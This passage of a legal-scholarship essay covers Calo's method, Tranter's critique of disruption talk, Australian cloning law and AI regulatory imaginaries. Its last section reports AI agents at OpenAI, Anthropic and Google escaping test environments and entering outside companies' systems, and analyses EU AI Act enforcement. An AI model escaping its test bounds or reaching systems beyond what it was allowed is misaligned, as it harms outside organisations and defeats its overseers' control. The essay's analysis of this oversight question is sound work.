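3. Analyse the legal position against a stated standard. This might be the situation before the technology arrived, an existing goal such as efficiency, or a new arrangement altogether.
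4. Choose an intervention and defend it.

Calo told UW News that many lawyers and policymakers expect technology simply to change, and think their job is to "scramble and accommodate the resulting disruption". He wants them to accept that the disruption isn't inevitable. His criticism is very close to Tranter's complaint that lawyers treat technology as something that arrives from outside society. Under Calo's third step, anyone who wants to restore the old order also has to say so and justify it, which exposes an assumption that Tranter thinks lawyers leave hidden.

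The reviewers mostly liked the book. Daniel Gervais, writing for Jotwell in May 2026, praised it for slowing lawyers down, but thought readers might want more about power and inequality. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, welcomed a teachable method. She found that it rests largely on "affordances", the actions a technology makes possible, and wanted fuller use of feminist theory and political economy. Wu objected that Calo contrasts government intervention with its absence, although governments are not the only ones who make rules. Reddit's moderators, for example, were among the first to regulate AI-generated posts. Wu also suggested using the method in reverse, to infer from existing laws how legislators understand a technology.

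None of the three reviewers mentions Tranter. In his interview with Hendrix, Calo credits the idea of law as a technology to Joshua Fairfield and sets it aside to concentrate on artefacts and systems. Even so, the third step includes a technology's effect on legal institutions, which leaves some room for Tranter's question. A lawyer could use the method to study digital legality by treating a court's own software as the technology and asking how it affects the court.

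## How talk of disruption shapes regulatory choices

A method such as Calo's helps once someone has decided to examine a technology closely. Tranter's critique also concerns an earlier stage, when people form a first impression of the technology and of what law could do about it. Talk of disruption leads them to picture the technology as a force arriving from outside society. Because it seems to be already on its way, they feel they have little time. They then consider only the legal responses that suit this picture, typically a ban, a licence or a new regulator.

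The steps in this argument come from different works. In *'The machine runs itself'*, Goding and Tranter observe that scholars increasingly use "disruption" to convey an urgency "of change and for change". The last step comes from Arvidsson and Tranter, who write that imaginaries affect which legal responses to AI become "imaginable and legitimate".

Any of the steps can fail. Legislators may hear the alarm and do nothing, or pass a law they would have passed anyway. To show that the language affected the law, a researcher would have to follow one technology from the first news coverage to legislation and find out which options were dropped and why. Goding and Tranter did a good part of this for cloning.

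### Twenty-three years of cloning law

Tranter and Vincent Goding, then a doctoral student at the University of the Sunshine Coast, followed Australian law on embryos and human cloning after the announcement of Dolly the sheep. They used the reports of four official inquiries, the statutes, parliamentary debates, press coverage and other scholars' studies of the process. They complain that scholars in their own field describe a disrupted present and a possible future but seldom ask how a legislature gets from one to the other.

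| Inquiry | Members | Main recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Health Ethics Committee, 1998 | Five people with backgrounds in science, ethics, law and politics | Ban human cloning and regulate embryo research | The government asked a parliamentary committee to review the report |
| Andrews, 2001 | Members of Parliament | A criminal ban, national licensing of embryo research, and a three-year moratorium on therapeutic cloning | Two Acts in 2002 |
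| Lockhart, 2005 | A former judge and experts | Keep the ban on cloning babies, but license therapeutic cloning | An amending Act in 2006 |
| Heerey, 2011 | A former judge and experts | Keep the law, with more powers for the licensing committee | The existing rules continued, but Parliament did not enact the new proposals |

Therapeutic cloning means making a cloned embryo for medical research rather than to produce a baby. The 2002 Acts required a review after three years, and the 2006 Act required another, so each time Parliament legislated, it also scheduled the next inquiry.

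The title phrase comes from Carl Schmitt, who described the modern state as a great machine that runs itself. Schmitt thought parliamentary debate had become decoration, like red flames painted on a radiator, while small committees made the real decisions in private. Goding and Tranter use his description but do not adopt his political conclusions. They look for evidence that experts controlled the content of the law, that consultation hid conflicts of value without resolving them, and that the process repeated itself.

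The 1998 working group chose not to consult the public because it saw a consensus against cloning human beings in statements by professional and community groups. The Andrews Committee consisted of politicians, but its report referred to the 1998 report 161 times and turned the earlier recommendations into a plan for legislation. Many members of Parliament then deferred to the committees. In 2006 Parliament accepted the substance of all but one of the Lockhart Review's 54 recommendations.

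The committees' treatment of reproductive cloning, the kind meant to produce a baby, is the best evidence that public alarm can remove an option from discussion. The Andrews Report spent twenty pages cataloguing submissions on the subject. The committee then agreed with the "emphatic opposition", saying its members had a "variety of reasons", which it didn't set out. The Lockhart Committee relied on "widespread feelings in the community" and on ethical and safety concerns that it didn't explain. Tranter's earlier study of Australian newspapers found that the press marginalised some positions, including arguments for allowing same-sex couples to use reproductive cloning. The ban may well have been right, and safety alone might have justified it, but nobody in authority had to make the case for it.

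Goding and Tranter overstate their evidence when they call the whole process "highly automated". Experts wrote most of the legislation's content, but politicians had to fight for it. In 2002 newspapers reported that Cabinet would ban research on surplus IVF embryos, against the Andrews Committee's advice, but Cabinet then changed its mind. Members who opposed both cloning and embryo research could not vote against both on a single bill, so Parliament split it in two. In 2006 Prime Minister John Howard announced that Cabinet had rejected the Lockhart Report, and retreated only after a backlash from colleagues. A senator then introduced the amending bill without the government's formal support.

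Goding and Tranter accept that Australia may be a special case. They call its public culture "Benthamite", after the English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, because governments there have long relied on standing commissions to propose new laws. They still think the pattern is general enough to matter elsewhere, although evidence from one country and one subject can't establish that.

The study also complicates the link between language and policy. The crisis event explains why the government asked for an inquiry in 1998, but it explains less about the statutes, which followed technical reports that committees wrote over several years. Goding and Tranter also do not trace the word "disruption" through the debates, most of which took place before it became fashionable in law. They say Australian law caught up with cloning and "possibly even overtook" it, which is hard to reconcile with the usual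 story that law always lags behind technology.

### When the story leads to inaction

Lawyers also tell such stories about their own work, and these can reduce urgency. Webley and colleagues attach a type of lawyer to each of their three narratives about legal technology. In the first, technology augments the work of the "True Legal Professional", whose role endures. The second draws on Christensen, and its hero is the "Technological Disruptor", an innovator with a new kind of legal business. The third, whose type is called "Death", follows the British writer Richard Susskind, who foresees the end of the profession as project managers and data specialists take over its work.

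They worry that these narratives can mislead lawyers or give them a reason not to act when they should. For example, a professional body that expects technology only to help its members has little reason to revise its rules, and one that expects the profession to disappear may think revision pointless.

The facts that Webley and colleagues collect don't fit any single story. Large firms were buying software to examine documents, while few lawyers could afford the research needed to choose the best systems. Deloitte estimated that automation could replace 39 per cent of legal jobs, and the McKinsey Global Institute put the figure at 23 per cent. Some of the pressure on lawyers, such as cuts in legal aid, had little to do with technology. Webley and colleagues propose a fourth narrative, "adaptive professionalism", in which lawyers adopt useful tools while keeping to ethical conduct, access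 to justice and the rule of law. This is advice about how lawyers should behave, and they don't test whether the other three narratives change what firms or regulators do.

Such stories may survive partly because people gain from telling them. Lachlan Robb and Tranter argue this in *Hype and cultural imaginary in law and technology* (2024), which begins with hype's role in raising money for inventions. Entrepreneurs excite investors about what an invention could earn. Robb and Tranter argue that scholars of law and technology similarly use hype to persuade lawyers, policymakers and the public that law needs to catch up.

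The comparison explains why correcting the history wouldn't be enough, since a scholar with a calmer story may attract less attention. It doesn't show that any particular warning is false, because a scholar can also benefit from an accurate one. Robb and Tranter want their colleagues to take the speculative and emotional effects of these stories seriously so that they can legislate for better futures. They don't ask them to become strictly rational. The Lockhart Committee, for example, counted "widespread feelings" as a reason for the ban but didn't examine them. Taking those feelings seriously could have meant asking whether people feared injury to a cloned child, the manufacture of children to order, or something they had seen in a film, because each fear would support a different law.

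Another remedy is to describe the technology in more familiar terms, as Tranter praised Crofts and van Rijswijk for doing with platforms. The description affects the regulatory choice. A government that thinks a platform is unprecedented will look for a new kind of law, while one that sees it as a corporation can begin with what it already knows about how companies gain power and avoid responsibility. Tranter's praise was a brief remark in a review, and the approach is only a starting point, since knowing that a ride-hailing firm is a corporation doesn't settle whether its drivers are employees.

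### Abundance and harm in the law of AI

Arvidsson and Tranter apply the critique to AI in their introduction to a 2026 symposium. In their account, the crisis event is the public's discovery of "semi-decent" language models in 2021 and 2022. They argue that the predictions that followed relied less on evidence of what AI had disrupted than on centuries-old stories about artificial life.

They find two imaginaries behind what they call the orthodox discussion of AI and law. The first is abundance. In this imagined future, innovation brings better products, more leisure and higher profits, and companies make AI to sell to other companies and to states that want efficiency and security. The relevant law is intellectual property, contract and corporate law, because a developer needs to own what it makes, license it to customers and raise money on a stock exchange. The state's main task is to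 support these arrangements and otherwise not interfere.

The second imaginary is harm. On this view, AI could injure people or make them obsolete, so the state must assess the risks, license some uses and set up specialist agencies to supervise developers. Arvidsson and Tranter's main example is the European Union's AI Act. They add that people who hold this view usually want the abundance too, and expect regulation to deliver it safely.

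Some want the state to let AI work, and others want the state to restrain it. Arvidsson and Tranter recognise in this disagreement an argument that has run within Western capitalism for about 150 years. They object that both sides treat AI as an object separate from the people and institutions around it. They call this assumption the "thingness" of AI and argue that it leaves out half the subject.

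The first of Arvidsson and Tranter's two alternatives returns to Tranter's idea of digital legality. If AI is becoming part of how law works, lawyers need to decide which values to build into it. Arvidsson and Tranter complain that legal scholars have left this to designers, who offer thin accounts of "fairness" and "transparency". The complaint is unfair to at least Brownsword, a legal scholar who has written at length about what regulators must protect when machines replace rules.

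The second alternative comes from the American theorist Donna Haraway, who used the cyborg to question the boundary between people and machines. If that boundary doesn't hold, law should deal with combinations of people and AI instead of one acting on the other. Two of the symposium's contributors give concrete examples. Chris Dent contrasts an official's decision, which has a date, with an AI system's assessment, which the system recalculates at every interaction. An appeal normally requires a decision to challenge, and it would be hard to say when the AI system had made one. Joaquín Santuber and colleagues study the AI Act's provision for human oversight. They built an installation in which visitors press large red buttons while software sorts video images by apparent threat, and the visitors and software respond to each other. They argue that enforced oversight can leave the human overseer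 more alienated from the system.

The charge of "thingness" is too broad for the AI Act. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the models they develop. A legislator who thought of AI simply as an outside force would have no reason to start with its makers. The Act's provision for oversight, though flawed, also assumes that people and systems work together. Courts still need to separate people from things for some purposes, such as deciding who pays for a loss.

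Arvidsson and Tranter's account of the two imaginaries is more persuasive, although in a short introduction they can only assert how common these are. If they are right, people will argue about AI as a choice between freeing a product and restraining a danger. A dispute over the AI Act in the second half of 2026 is a test of this prediction.

### The AI Act and the agents that left the laboratory

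In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and entered the computer systems of outside organisations. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the European Commission was investigating, and lawyers began to argue about whether it could do so.

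The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for advanced models since 2 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg story of 4 December reporting that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

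Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also said that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

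Tranter does not apply his critique to this dispute himself, but it brings out features that the legal argument passes over. The virus is another version of Frankenstein's creature. It makes the moment of escape seem decisive, and both Scannell and the official reason from that moment. Scannell thinks that what began as a test is still a test after the agent has left, while the official thinks the law can act once the agent is out and has done something. As reported, neither says much about the people who designed the test and decided what the agent could reach. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports the company's explanation that its model had treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. That sounds more like a badly bounded test than a creature breaking out, and it fits Arvidsson and Tranter's second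 alternative, which is to examine the combination of people and machine.

The research exemption also brings the imaginary of abundance, in which developers should be free to invent, into an Act that otherwise reflects the imaginary of harm. The companies' tests were research, but they also did the kind of damage the Act is meant to prevent, so each side can cite part of the same law.

In the template, a claim that the law never foresaw a technology usually introduces a demand for new law. In this dispute, it supports the conclusion that existing law doesn't apply, which would benefit the companies. Talk of an unprecedented technology can therefore help to prevent regulation as well as prompt it. The Commission has resisted calls for new safeguards and told reporters that the EU has "everything in place".

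None of this decides the case. The gap may be a real one, and lawyers will have to settle several points by reading the Act:

- *What the exemption protects.* It might cover testing as an activity, whatever happens next, or only testing that stays inside the test environment.
- *Whether an unreleased model counts.* Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built on ideas such as "placing on the market". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under it. This matters because OpenAI found that a research model used only inside the company had played the broadest confirmed part in its incident.
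- *When the duty to assess risk begins.* The Commission told Soares's publication that this duty runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.
- *What effect in Europe is enough.* The official's test depends on an impact on the EU market, and the Commission has asked the companies whether the breaches reached any organisations based in the EU.

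The Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. If the duties apply throughout a model's life, an escape is evidence that a company may have broken them earlier, and the AI Office could enforce the Act without waiting for one. If the AI Office can act only after an escape, the duties during testing have little force. The official may simply have been describing when the Commission would choose to act, but a court can't determine what the exemption means from a choice about enforcement.

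Talk of an AI agent escaping also tends to hide a question that Gori raised. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Under the second approach, regulators would look at how staff set up the test, what access they gave the agent and who was watching.
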